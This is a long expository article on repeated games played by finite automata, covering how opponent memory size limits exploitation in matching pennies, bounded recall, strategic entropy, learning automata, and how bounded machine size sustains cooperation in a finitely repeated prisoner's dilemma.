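| Size exponent θ | Attacker's accuracy | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 56% | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 68% | −0.37 |
| 0.25 | 79% | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | 89% | −0.78 |
| 0.75 | 96% | −0.92 |
| 1 | 100% | −1 |

The first few bits of memory add the most to the attacker's gain. With a tenth of the memory that perfect prediction requires, the attacker earns more than a third of the possible gain. With 1.999ⁿ states, it would mispredict only about one round in 22,000 against an oblivious opponent.

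The attacker can reach these accuracies by storing a compressed copy of the cycle. In a crude version, it divides the cycle into blocks of three rounds, records whether heads or tails was more common in each block, and plays against that side whenever the block repeats. This takes one bit for every three rounds, so θ is about ⅓. A quarter of the blocks contain three equal tosses, which the attacker predicts perfectly, and in the rest it gets two out of three right, averaging 75%. The formula allows 83% at θ = ⅓, and better summaries of longer blocks come close to that. Peretz credits the original construction to Neyman's *Learning Effectiveness and Memory Size* (2008). In Peretz's own version, a single deterministic automaton achieves the same accuracy against every cycle, even if the attacker knows only an upper limit on the cycle's length. The blocks have to be much shorter than the cycle,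 because an attacker that waited until the end to compress would need enough memory for the full sequence.

Neyman's general formula covers every zero-sum game with an oblivious player 1. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that one player's action reveals about the other's, which equals the entropy of player 1's action plus the entropy of the attacker's action, minus the entropy of the pair. Player 1 first chooses how often to play each action. The attacker then correlates its actions with player 1's in the way that hurts player 1 most, keeping the mutual information at or below θ. Player 1's best result under this constraint is the limit of the value of the repeated game. In matching pennies, a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a prediction with accuracy a leaves H(a) of it, so the mutual information is 1 − H(a), as in the count above.

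When θ is 0, the attacker's actions must be independent of player 1's, and player 1 gets the value of the stage game. The mutual information between their actions can never exceed log₂ b, so a limit θ at or above that level has no effect, and player 1 gets only the pure maxmin. Against an oblivious player, Ben-Porath's theorem and the threshold of Neyman and Spencer correspond to these two extremes of θ.

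By the formula, the requirement can also be much lower in a particular game. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies may also pass, which loses half a point whatever the attacker does, so the pure maxmin is −½. Tossing coins is better than passing as long as the attacker's accuracy is below 75%, and an accuracy of 75% takes only 0.19 bits per round. Beyond that, player 1 does best to pass in every round. Mixing passes with coin tosses does not help, because the attacker can use all its memory on the tosses. An attacker with θ = 0.19 therefore holds an oblivious player 1 to the pure maxmin, although the general threshold for two actions is 1.

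### Opponents that react

If player 1's machine can react to the attacker, player 1's defence is at least as good, because player 1 can still choose an oblivious automaton. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits for an attacker facing any n-state player who plays well. Nobody has shown how much reacting can improve the defence.

It might matter, because a 10,000-round cycle of coin tosses takes 10,000 bits to describe, while the full table of a reactive machine with 10,000 states takes about 276,000. An attacker that wins every round can ignore nearly all of that table. An attacker that is wrong in a tenth of the rounds also triggers the transitions that follow a win for player 1, and player 1 might be able to hide something in them.

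Neyman conjectured that for reactive players, too, the value of the repeated game converges for every θ, with at most one exception where it could jump, and that the limit changes continuously with θ everywhere else. Neyman and Spencer ruled out a jump at log₂ b, where it might have seemed most likely. The rest of the conjecture still appears to be open.

Baskov (2019), in *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata*, lets the players choose their own sizes, with a penalty proportional to the number of states, and proves that the value approaches the stage-game value as the penalty goes to zero. The random cycle makes this plausible. At a penalty of one millionth of a point per state, a 10,000-round cycle in matching pennies reduces player 1's payoff by 0.01. The penalty for a million states would be a full point per round, which is the most the attacker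 could win, and even those states would gain it only about 0.05. Here the penalty for an exponential lead in size always exceeds the gain. Neyman's conjecture concerns an attacker that has such a lead without a penalty, a case this result does not cover.

### What the sizes mean in bits

An automaton with n states holds log₂ n bits of memory during play, which is just enough to keep its place in an n-round cycle. For near-perfect prediction in matching pennies, the attacker needs about n bits, enough to write the cycle down. When n is 10,000, the figures are as follows:

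| | Memory during play |
|---|---|
| Player 1, keeping its place in the cycle | 13.3 bits |
| Attacker with a million states | 20 bits |
| Attacker with 55% accuracy | at least 72 bits |
| Attacker with 68% accuracy | about 1,000 bits |
| Attacker with 89% accuracy | about 5,000 bits |
| Attacker with near-perfect accuracy | about 10,000 bits |

The gap remains exponential when both players' memory is measured in bits. A player with 20 bits can follow a cycle of about a million rounds, and the attacker would have to store about 130 kilobytes to predict it. Against a player with 40 bits, the attacker would need about 137 gigabytes. Only the first amount is trivial for a computer, so the protection's practical value depends heavily on the absolute sizes.

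Much of the gap arises because the theorems measure an automaton's working memory but not the length of its program. Player 1's random sequence is part of its action function, which does not count toward its size. The attacker's action and transition functions do not count either, but they must be fixed before the attacker can know the sequence. It must therefore store anything it learns about the sequence in its current state, which does count. If the measure included each machine's description, player 1 would need about n bits to write down a random cycle, roughly as many as the attacker needs to remember it.

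Ben-Porath shows that the protection holds for any measure of complexity that agrees with the number of states up to a polynomial in the number of bits, provided the attacker has at most polynomially more bits than player 1. Counting the entries of the transition table instead of the states, for example, adds only one bit in matching pennies. As with the earlier theorem, this is a result about the limit, and the automata may have to be very large before the protection takes effect. A 10,000-round cycle corresponds to 13.3 bits, and an attacker with the cube of that, about 2,300 bits of memory, could predict the cycle with an accuracy of about 78%.

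### Players who remember only recent rounds

Ehud Lehrer proved a similar theorem in 1988 for players with bounded recall. If player 1 recalls the last n rounds and the attacker recalls the last m, player 1 can again secure nearly the value of the stage game when m is subexponential in n.

In Neyman's proof, Player 1 draws a random cycle of moves much longer than the attacker's recall. A player who remembers only the last n rounds can follow the cycle if no stretch of n moves occurs in it twice, because the last n moves then identify the current position. For a cycle of k coin tosses, the chance of a repeated stretch is at most k²/2^(n/3). In matching pennies, each round has four possible outcomes, so an attacker who remembers m rounds is equivalent to an automaton with at most 4ᵐ states. Its memory therefore holds at most 2m bits, which is very few per round of the cycle if k is much larger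 than m.

For example, let player 1 recall 150 rounds and the attacker 1,000, and let the cycle be a million rounds long. The chance that some stretch of 150 moves occurs twice is below one in a thousand. The attacker has at most 2,000 bits for a million rounds, so θ is at most 0.002 and the attacker's expected accuracy is at most about 52.6%, as in the first example. To do much better, the attacker would need to recall a sizeable part of the cycle.

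A strategy that needs only a few states can still require unbounded recall. Ben-Porath's four-state strategy in the prisoner's dilemma never forgives a defection in round 1, so the player must always remember that round. An automaton can store this information in its state, but a player with bounded recall remembers only the most recent rounds.

In *The strategic value of recall*, Peretz (2012) replaced Lehrer's limit theorem with an explicit formula for the value in terms of the stage game, the length of the match and each player's recall. *Growth of Strategy Sets* considers recall that lengthens during the game. A player who can recall at least K log t rounds in round t, for a certain constant K, can guarantee the stage-game value even against an opponent who remembers everything. The logarithm fits the argument about repeated stretches, because the longest stretch that occurs twice in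 t coin tosses is typically of order log t long. A player can therefore keep its place in an ever-longer random sequence while remembering a share of the past that shrinks toward zero.

### Fresh coins, and doing without coins

A player who can randomize afresh in every round does not need a random cycle. A one-state machine that plays the optimal mixed action each round secures the value of any zero-sum game on average, as flipping a coin does in matching pennies. A machine that can randomize its transitions but not its actions needs one state for each action. In matching pennies, it has a heads state and a tails state, and after every round it moves to either state with probability ½.

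Neyman points out that no random choice among deterministic finite automata, however large, can reproduce the one-state machine that tosses a coin in every round, because a deterministic finite automaton eventually cycles against any finite deterministic opponent. The initial draw gives player 1 only n random bits, which it reuses in every cycle. An attacker with enough memory can record those bits, but recording fresh coin tosses would not help it predict later ones.

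Randomizing during play gives the attacker no comparable benefit. Neyman's formula for an oblivious player 1 stays the same even if the attacker's machine can randomize both its actions and its transitions and can also change its rules over time.

A player with enough extra states can protect itself without randomizing. In Neyman's Proposition 2, the player who wants protection has n states and the opponent has a smaller number, m. If n grows faster than m log m, some fixed sequence of n moves secures nearly the stage-game value against every m-state opponent, even one chosen with full knowledge of the sequence.

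The proof again adds up small probabilities, this time over all the machines the opponent could have. There are roughly 10²⁴ ten-state machines for matching pennies, and each has a probability of at most e^(−0.005n) of predicting more than 55% of a random n-round cycle. Once n reaches about 11,100, these probabilities sum to less than 1, so there is at least one sequence of that length for which none of the machines predicts more than 55% of the moves. Against machines with 100 states, a sequence of 199,000 moves is long enough.

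*On the Complexity of Coordination* showed that an opponent that knows the sequence can match nearly all of it once m ln m exceeds a constant times n, so the condition on n cannot be much weaker. The proposition also fails against an opponent with a clock, although the random cycle still works. A one-state opponent that uses the clock to read from a prepared list of moves can beat any deterministic strategy, because the list can contain the best reply for every round.

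## How many rounds exploitation takes, and whether it can be learned during play

The theorems on size use long-run averages, which early losses don't affect, but in a match limited to T rounds those losses lower the attacker's average. Neyman's random-block attack on a ten-state machine in matching pennies can take about five million rounds to find its winning cycle. An attacker with no limit on its size needs far fewer. Neyman and Okada (1999), in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*, proved that such an attacker holds an n-state player to the pure maxmin in the limit if T grows faster than n log n.

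### A majority vote among machines

A short proof that first appeared in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) bounds how many times the attacker mispredicts player 1's move. The attacker starts with a list of every n-state machine that player 1 could be using. Before each round, it works out what each machine still on the list would do next, predicts the most common move, and plays the best reply to it. If the prediction is wrong, the attacker removes every machine that would not have made player 1's actual move. This removes at least half of the remaining machines, so the number of wrong predictions is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of machines originally on the list.

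In matching pennies, a machine with n states can be specified in n²ⁿ⁺¹ · 2ⁿ ways, but renumbering the states doesn't change its behaviour. Dividing by the n! possible numberings leaves at most 2⁵⁸ different behaviours for n = 10, and the attacker loses at most 57 rounds. Each loss adds 2 points to player 1's total, because player 1 gets 1 in that round instead of −1.

| Player 1's states | Most rounds the attacker can lose | Match length at which player 1 averages at most −0.9 |
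|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 910 | 18,200 |
| 1,000 | 12,412 | 248,240 |

The bound holds against each machine separately, so player 1 gains nothing by choosing its machine at random. The attacker needs a lot of memory and computation to be this fast. Against a ten-state machine, it has to consult a list of up to 3 × 10¹⁷ behaviours before every move.

### What a bit of randomness is worth

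Neyman and Okada's original proof uses strategic entropy, which they define as the entropy of the sequence of play that a mixed strategy produces against whichever opposing strategy makes that entropy largest. If player 1 draws one of 2⁵⁸ behaviours and the attacker's strategy is deterministic, the draw determines all the play that follows, so the match contains at most 58 bits of uncertainty, however long it lasts.

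The entropy of a match is the sum, over all rounds, of the uncertainty about player 1's next move given all earlier play. Each unpredictable move therefore uses up some of player 1's entropy, which is of order n log n bits. If T grows faster than n log n, the average uncertainty per round falls to zero, and an attacker who knows the probabilities of the draw can predict nearly every move.

Neyman and Okada (2000) calculated the best payoff for any supply of random bits in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*. In matching pennies, a player with h bits per round, where h is at most 1, can average at most −1 + h, so each bit adds up to one point to the player's total over the match. Player 1 does best to use whole bits, tossing a fair coin each round until the supply runs out and then repeating one move. Spreading the bits thinly is worse. With half a bit in every round, player 1 shows one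 side 89% of the time and averages −0.78. Tossing a fair coin in every other round uses the same number of bits and averages −0.5.

This limit is tighter than the one from the majority vote, because an attacker facing a fair coin loses the round only half the time. With 58 bits, player 1's expected total is at most 58 points above the minimum, while 57 lost rounds would allow 114.

In *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games*, O'Connell and Stearns (2003) let player 1 choose any K strategies, of any size, and randomize among them. They prove that player 1 can play optimally with strategies that ignore the opponent's moves. The opponent's last move does not change the game that remains, so if one continuation is better for player 1, player 1 can use it whichever move the opponent made. Player 1 also gains nothing by delaying its random choices. With eight strategies in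 matching pennies, player 1 chooses its first three moves by coin toss and then shows heads for the rest of the match, so its expected total payoff over T rounds is −(T − 3).

### Matches of fewer than n log n rounds

A player free to choose any 2⁵⁸ strategies could toss 58 coins in a row, but ten-state machines may not do as well. The random cycle from the previous section provides only n bits, which protect player 1 for n rounds against an attacker who remembers everything. The other bits are in the transition table, and they affect play only as the attacker's moves trigger different transitions. For example, an attacker who shows heads in every round never learns what the machine would do after tails.

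Neyman conjectured that player 1 can still use these bits to secure the value of the stage game in the limit whenever T grows more slowly than n log n. A proof would need a random choice of reactive machines that keeps producing nearly one new bit per round, whatever the attacker does. Neyman and Spencer listed the conjecture as open in 2008, and it is unclear whether anyone has settled it since.

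The uncertainty concerns only attackers with very large machines. Neyman showed that if the attacker has at most e^(ε²n) states, for a small ε, player 1 can secure the stage-game value to within ε in a match of any length.

### Memory that grows during the match

A player whose memory grows can keep drawing on new random bits, so recalling the last K log t rounds at round t can protect it even against an opponent with full recall. *Growth of Strategy Sets, Entropy, and Nonstationary Bounded Recall* (Neyman and Okada, 2005) gives upper and lower bounds on the K required. In matching pennies, recall that stays a fixed proportion above 2 log₂ t is enough for this protection, while recall that stays a fixed proportion below ½ log₂ t secures only −1. At round one million, these thresholds are about 40 and 10 rounds. The theorems don't cover the range between them.

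The lower limit comes from counting histories. Each round of matching pennies has four possible outcomes, so a player who recalls c log₂ t rounds can distinguish about t²ᶜ recent histories. If c is below ½, this number grows more slowly than t. The player then has too few histories to assign a new random move to each round, and the number of random bits per round falls to zero as t grows.

The attacker can again use a majority vote, although the list of possible strategies is now infinite. It divides the match into blocks and, within each block, treats strategies as identical if they cannot play differently before the block ends, which leaves a finite list. The blocks grow longer, so wrong predictions make up a shrinking share of the rounds in each one.

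### Learning from losses in matching pennies

The majority vote is impractical because the list of machines is so long. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) gives a strategy for matching pennies that needs no list. The strategy beats every finite automaton, and the rounds it takes to win permanently and the computation it needs both grow only polynomially in n.

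They adapted methods by Angluin and by Rivest and Schapire for reconstructing an automaton from its behaviour. Those methods require a teacher who supplies a counterexample whenever the learner's guess about the automaton is wrong. In matching pennies the learner needs no teacher, because a loss serves as the counterexample, and a wrong guess that never causes a loss does no harm.

The attacker cannot restart player 1's machine, so it uses a probe to tell which state the machine is in. The probe is a fixed sequence of moves that the attacker plays whether they win or lose. Player 1's moves during the probe serve as a label, and the attacker keeps a list of winning replies for each label. Whenever a label comes up, the attacker plays its list and then tries heads. If heads wins, the attacker adds it to the list; otherwise it adds tails, which would have won. Then it plays the probe again.

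Suppose player 1's machine repeats heads, heads, tails. The attacker starts with an empty probe, so every situation has the same label.

| Round | Player 1 shows | Attacker shows | Winner | Attacker's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads (trial) | player 1 | tails |
| 2 | heads | tails (from list) | attacker | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads (trial) | attacker | tails, heads |
| 4 | heads | tails (from list) | attacker | tails, heads |
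| 5 | heads | heads (from list) | player 1 | discarded |

The loss in round 5 is the counterexample. The same list won in rounds 2 and 3, so the machine must have been in different states at the start of rounds 2 and 4. The attacker adds the list to the probe, making it tails then heads, and starts new lists. During the new probe, Player 1 plays heads-heads, heads-tails or tails-heads, and each pair identifies one of the three states.

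Each such loss distinguishes at least one pair of states that the old probe did not. A machine with n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a ten-state machine can force at most 45 extensions of the probe. Once the attacker has won n² + 3n rounds in a row from one list, the machine must be in a losing cycle. The attacker then identifies the cycle and repeats the winning replies forever.

The attacker doesn't need to know n. It starts by assuming that n is 2 and doubles this estimate whenever play contradicts it. No finite automaton can beat machines of every size, but this attacker is a program whose memory grows with its estimate of n.

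The method can be slow for small machines even though the number of rounds grows polynomially. If the attacker knows that n is 10, the bounds in the proof add up to about 180 million rounds, many more than the random-block attack needs. For n = 40, the bounds add up to about 4 × 10¹³ rounds, compared with 4 × 10¹⁷ for the random-block attack. These are worst cases, and the attacker may lose many early rounds because it doesn't choose its probe moves to win.

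This is consistent with the theorem that the attacker needs exponentially many states. For n = 10, the probe can grow to 5,850 moves. The attacker stores it along with ten labels of the same length and ten lists, which takes up to about 66,000 bits. A finite automaton would need a state for every possible content of that memory, or as many as 2⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, far more than the lower bound of about 2¹¹ for a machine that beats all ten-state machines.

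The method also relies on player 1's machine being deterministic. Fortnow and Whang describe a randomizing automaton that has no best reply. It starts by showing heads. Each time the attacker also shows heads, and so loses the round, the automaton has a 50% chance of moving to a state where it shows heads forever. If the attacker shows tails before that has happened, the automaton tosses coins for the rest of the match. An attacker who shows heads k times and then switches to tails has an expected average payoff of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Showing heads once more before switching always raises this average, but an attacker who never switches loses every round.

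### A combination lock in the prisoner's dilemma

In matching pennies, a player who predicts the opponent's next move can earn 1 whichever move it is. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply earns 4 if the opponent cooperates but only 1 if the opponent defects. An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore reward or punish the player's earlier moves, which can make learning exponentially slow.

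Fortnow and Whang prove this with an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player makes a particular sequence of n − 1 moves, and then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. If the other player cooperates while the lock is open, it closes and the player must enter the combination again. The following four-state lock has the combination C, D, C:

| State | Action | Next state if the other player plays C | Next state if the other player plays D |
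|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | D | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | D | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | D | 4 | 1 |
| 4 (open) | C | 1 | 4 |

A player who knows the combination enters it and then defects forever, earning 4 in every later round. Other players earn at most 1 per round until they find it. The closed lock defects after every move, so players can't tell which of their moves were correct. Any deterministic strategy therefore plays a fixed sequence of moves against a closed lock. When n is more than 2, the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ moves of that sequence are too few to contain all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so at least one n-state lock is still closed to that strategy after 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds.

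An efficient search takes only slightly longer. The ten moves CCCDCDDDCC contain all eight combinations of length three, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 2 moves are enough for a lock with n states. For a ten-state lock this is 520 rounds. Such a search cooperates about half the time, so it scores about half a point less per round than constant defection, or 260 points less over the whole search. Once the lock is open, the player gains 3 points more per round and makes up this loss within 90 rounds. For a 41-state lock, however, the search could take a trillion rounds.

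The lock is easy to predict but hard to exploit. An observer who always expects it to defect is wrong only once before the player first earns a 4, in the round after the combination is complete. The n log n bound limits the number of wrong predictions, and only that number matters in a zero-sum game where the attacker wants to hold player 1 to the pure maxmin. The bound doesn't limit how long a player may have to search for a sequence of moves that changes the opponent's behaviour.

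More capable opponents can prevent learning altogether. Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time opponent for the prisoner's dilemma that searches for a program that reproduces the player's moves. Whenever it finds one that matches a certain earlier move, it defects for about as many rounds as the match has lasted so far. As a result, the average payoff of any player that follows a program repeatedly falls to 2.5 or below, although a strategy that no program can carry out would earn 4. In matching pennies, however, a player can beat every polynomial-time opponent by assuming that the opponent uses the first program on a list of all polynomial-time programs, and moving on to the next program after each loss.

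### Opponents that never forgive

Some machines in the prisoner's dilemma punish an early move forever, which makes it impossible to play optimally against every opponent. Suppose the opponent uses either permanent punishment or a machine that always cooperates. The two behave identically until the player defects. The best strategy against permanent punishment never defects and averages 3, while the best strategy against constant cooperation always defects and averages 4. A player can find out which machine it faces only by defecting, and against permanent punishment that reduces its later average to at most 1.

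Gilboa and Samet considered only automata that can get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang allow any finite automaton but give the player a grace period. They compare a strategy only with others that make the same moves for some finite number of opening rounds. By this standard, some computable strategy is eventually optimal against every finite automaton. The strategy first steers the opponent's automaton into a group of states that the automaton can never leave, then learns how to play against that group.

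This guarantee is much weaker than it may sound, because a player who triggers permanent punishment in round 1 and earns 1 forever still counts as eventually optimal, since nothing better is possible after that move. The grace period leaves payoffs lost to exploration out of the comparison. It doesn't make learning fast either, since a combination lock can return to any of its states but still takes exponentially many rounds to open.

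### Finding the length of a cycle

Learning is much faster when the opponent is oblivious. But an attacker that stores a compressed copy of player 1's cycle needs some information about the cycle's length. Peretz studied how much time and memory the attacker needs to get this information when it knows only that the length is at most n.

A machine can find a large divisor of the cycle length in slightly more than 2n rounds, with memory of order √(n log n) bits. For n = 10,000, the counts in the proof come to under 2,000 bits, whereas writing down the cycle could take 10,000. The machine looks for a landmark, a short stretch of moves that isn't made up of a much shorter repeating pattern. A landmark cannot recur within a few rounds of its last appearance, so it appears rarely enough for the machine to record the times in little memory. The pattern of these times repeats with a period that divides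 the cycle length. If the sequence contains no landmark, it is repetitive enough that the machine can store it directly.

Finding the exact cycle length is harder. For a deterministic machine, the number of rounds times the bits of memory must be at least of order n². Suppose x and y are different blocks of moves of the same prime length p, and repeating x puts the machine in the same sequence of states at the ends of the blocks as repeating y. Alternating x and y then produces that sequence too, so the machine gives the same answer in all three cases. But alternating the blocks doubles the cycle length, so at least one answer is wrong. To avoid this error, the machine needs a different sequence of states for each of the 2ᵖ possible blocks, which requires either a lot of memory or a lot of rounds.

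Randomness removes most of this overhead. A machine that compares short random fingerprints of blocks, instead of the blocks themselves, finds the exact length in about 4n rounds with probability above 1 − 1/n. It again needs memory of order √(n log n) bits.

For matching pennies, the divisor is enough for Peretz's deterministic attacker from the previous section to settle into its final cycle within about 4n rounds. Neyman's earlier attacker needed on the order of n log n rounds just to learn the cycle length, and succeeded only with high probability.

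### When both players adjust gradually

In all of these results, one player learns while the other keeps a fixed machine. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium in Learning*, let both players learn. Each player randomizes its move in every round and keeps adjusting its probabilities in the direction that would raise its own long-run payoff. In matching pennies, if neither player has any memory, their probabilities circle around the equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin. If both remember the last round, their probabilities move away from the equilibrium. If only one remembers it, both players' probabilities converge to the equilibrium.

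Suppose the player with memory wins when the coins match, and shows heads 70% of the time after the opponent showed heads and 30% of the time after tails. If the opponent shows heads with probability y, this player gains 0.4(2y − 1)² per round on average. An opponent who shows heads 70% of the time loses 0.064 per round, and one who tosses a fair coin loses nothing. Because any bias makes the opponent lose on average, gradual adjustment leads it to y = ½. Against a player without memory, who shows heads with a fixed probability, the opponent would instead gain by always showing the side that player shows less often. That player would then adjust in turn, so play between two players without memory cycles.

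By learning to exploit the opponent's bias, the player with the longer memory therefore causes the opponent to remove it, so the advantage disappears and the average payoff returns to 0. Fujimoto and colleagues prove convergence from nearby starting points in games with two actions per player, when one player remembers one round and the other remembers none. In simulations, they also found convergence when one player remembered two rounds and the other remembered one, and in rock-paper-scissors when one player remembered one round and the other remembered none. Their players calculate the effect of each adjustment almost exactly, but real players would have to estimate it from the results of play.

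Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024), in *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry*, consider a player who remembers only the opponent's last move. They show that this player becomes more exploitative as long as the opponent's probabilities are not at equilibrium, and that once it exploits the opponent, both players converge. These results and their simulations suggest that play reaches the equilibrium from any starting point.

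## Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length

In a prisoner's dilemma that never ends, two players who punish defection permanently have no reason to defect. If both know that the match lasts exactly T rounds, defection in round T cannot be punished, and players with unlimited strategies end up defecting in every round. Limits on the size of their machines can prevent this and leave both players better off, whereas in a zero-sum game a limit on one player's machine can only hurt that player.

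### Why unlimited players always defect

In the last round, T, defection earns more than cooperation against either move, and the opponent cannot respond later. Both players therefore defect in round T, whatever happened before. Nothing they do in round T − 1 can change that, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round T − 2 and so on, back to round 1. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

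A slightly different argument shows that no equilibrium of any kind contains cooperation. Suppose one did, and consider the last round in which either player might cooperate. That player could instead defect in that round and every later one. The player would gain 1 point in that round and lose nothing afterwards, because both players earn 1 in each later round of the supposed equilibrium, and a player who defects never earns less than 1.

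Neyman adds that even private advice from a mediator can't bring about cooperation, and contrasts this with experiments, in which real players cooperate to some extent.

The backward argument requires T to be common knowledge, which means that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge enables cooperation, even between players with no limit on the complexity of their strategies. The theorems on automata keep T common knowledge and limit the size of the machines instead.

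### Machines too small to count

Suppose T is 100 and both players use tit-for-tat. They cooperate throughout and score 300 points each. A player who instead defects for L rounds in a row and then returns to cooperation loses 2L points, because the opponent retaliates for the last defection while the player cooperates. If the defections continue to the end of the match, the opponent cannot retaliate for the last one, and the loss is only 2L − 3.

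| Deviation from tit-for-tat | Change in the deviator's total |
|---|---|
| Defect only in round 50 | −2 |
| Defect in rounds 91 to 100 | −17 |
| Defect in rounds 99 and 100 | −1 |
| Defect only in round 100 | +1 |

The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect once. A machine needs 100 states to do this. Its opponent cooperates in every round, so the machine can count rounds only by changing state. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat its earlier moves, and its first defection could not come in round 100.

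Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium if both players have between 2 and 99 states. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, states this for a match of any length n and machines with fewer than n states. A player can't gain by choosing a machine at random either, since none of the machines they might choose can gain.

The equilibrium changes only slightly if player 2 has no limit on states and player 1 has at most 98. Player 2 now plays tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and defects in round 100, for a total of 301. Player 1 still plays tit-for-tat and gets 297. Player 1 would gain 2 points by defecting in rounds 99 and 100, but that takes 99 states, and no smaller machine can improve on 297. Backward induction therefore stops after one step, because player 1 is unable to take the next one. Player 1 loses 3 points by being exploited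 in the last round, which is small compared with the 197 points it gains over mutual defection.

None of this guarantees cooperation. Two machines that always defect are in equilibrium whatever their size limits, since neither can gain by cooperating alone.

### Using up the states of a larger machine

A machine with 1,000 states can easily count to 100, so tit-for-tat is no longer safe. The players can still sustain cooperation if each gives the other something to remember. They begin by exchanging randomly chosen moves, which the slides call business cards, and must later prove repeatedly that they remember them. Another set of slides, Yue and Mengrui's *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, describes the purpose as filling memory that a player might otherwise use deviously.

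The slides give only an outline. One way to fill it in, with cards of ten moves, is the following:

1. In rounds 1 to 10, each player plays ten moves drawn at random before the match. These are its card.
2. In rounds 11 to 20, each player plays the opposite of its own card.
3. Both players cooperate for 89 rounds and then defect once, to mark the start of a check.
4. The check lasts ten rounds. Both players cooperate in each round for which the two cards have the same move and defect in each round for which they differ. Then they return to step 3.

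After any unexpected move from step 2 onwards, the other player defects for the rest of the match.

Step 2 ensures that neither player gains an advantage from their choice of card. If both players cooperated in round 1, they both defect in round 11 and each earn 3 + 1 = 4 points over the two rounds. If one exploited the other in round 1, the roles are reversed in round 11, and each still earns 4 points. Every pair of cards therefore gives both players exactly 40 points over the first 20 rounds. In the check, the players always make the same move, so they earn equal amounts there too. A player also can't choose a card that makes the check easier, because combining any card with a random one gives a random result.

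A player's own card takes up no states because it is built into the machine. The machine's state must record which of the 1,024 possible cards the opponent has and the current position in the 100-round cycle formed by steps 3 and 4, which takes 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 states. The opening takes another 11,263 and permanent punishment takes one, for a total of 113,664.

Suppose the match lasts 20 of these cycles, or 2,020 rounds including the opening, and each player has 113,664 states. That is 56 times the number of rounds, yet the machine cannot use its states to count. To defect at the last opportunity, it would have to keep track of the cycle as well as the card, which would take about 2,000 states for each card, or about two million in all.

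A cheat could try to free states by ignoring some cards. Counting to the end for a single card takes at least 1,800 extra states, as many as the machine uses for 16 or more other cards, and gains 1 point if that card comes up. If an ignored card comes up, the machine fails the first check and earns about 1 point per round instead of 2.9 for the rest of the match, a loss of more than 3,500 points.

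The example is not quite an exact equilibrium, because a cleverly designed machine may be able to save some of the states used in the opening. A full proof has to rule this out. But even if the machine saved all 11,263 states, it could count to the end for only about six of the 1,024 cards, and its expected gain over the whole match would be less than 0.01 points.

Each player averages about 2.87 points per round. Longer stretches of cooperation between the checks bring the average closer to 3, if the match is long enough to contain them.

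The length of the card limits how far the number of states can exceed T. Doubling the number of states adds only one move to the card. Filling a machine with 10³⁰ states takes a card of fewer than 100 moves, which is negligible in a match of 100,000 rounds. But if the number of states is exponential in T, the card takes up a fixed share of the match, and near 2ᵀ states it leaves no time for cooperation.

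### How large the machines can be

Neyman's original theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, covers machines whose size is polynomial in the number of rounds, T. For every whole number k, if T is large enough and both sizes lie between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ, some mixed equilibrium gives both players payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. If a million rounds is enough for k = 10, then two machines with between 4 and 10⁶⁰ states each have an equilibrium in which both players average at least 2.9. The theorem doesn't give a minimum T, so a million rounds might be too few.

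Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result in 1994 to much larger machines, and they limited only one of the two players. Tillett, in *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives their theorem with its constant. For any ε, if at least one machine has fewer than 2^(cT) states, where c = ε/(6(1 + ε)), the game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player averages at least 3 − ε. The table shows how much memory the smaller machine can have:

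| Rounds | Memory limit for an average of 2.9 | Memory limit for an average of 2.5 | Memory limit for an average of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 bits | 55 bits | 83 bits |
| 10,000 | 151 bits | 555 bits | 833 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 15,151 bits | 55,555 bits | 83,333 bits |

In a match of a thousand rounds, 15 bits correspond to about 33,000 states. The other player can have any number of states.

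The card exchange suggests why limiting one player is enough to sustain cooperation, even when the other's capability is unlimited. Storing the larger player's card uses all of the smaller machine's states. The larger player remembers everything and counts the rounds, so it defects at the last opportunity and gains a point. The smaller player would gain by defecting just before that, but it has no states left for counting.

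Theorem 5 in Neyman's 1997 chapter extends this to other two-player games and other outcomes. The smaller machine's size must grow without limit as T does, but subexponentially in T, while the larger machine can be any size. Then, for every feasible pair of average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that gives each player at least 1, some equilibrium has average payoffs arbitrarily close to that pair. The threshold is 1 because an opponent who always defects can hold a player to that payoff.

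Many of these outcomes are lopsided. If one player cooperates in every round and the other defects in two rounds out of three, the first averages 1 and the second averages 3⅔. By Theorem 5, outcomes close to this exist with either player in the better position, so the player with the larger machine may get barely more than mutual defection would give.

Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) gives a fuller treatment. Its main result covers two-player games in which the number of rounds and both machine sizes are at least n, and at least one machine's size is subexponential in n. As n grows, the set of equilibrium payoffs converges to the set of feasible payoffs that give each player at least its punishment level. *Codification schemes and finite automata* (Urbano and Hernandez, 2006) uses coding theory to improve the bounds on machine size.

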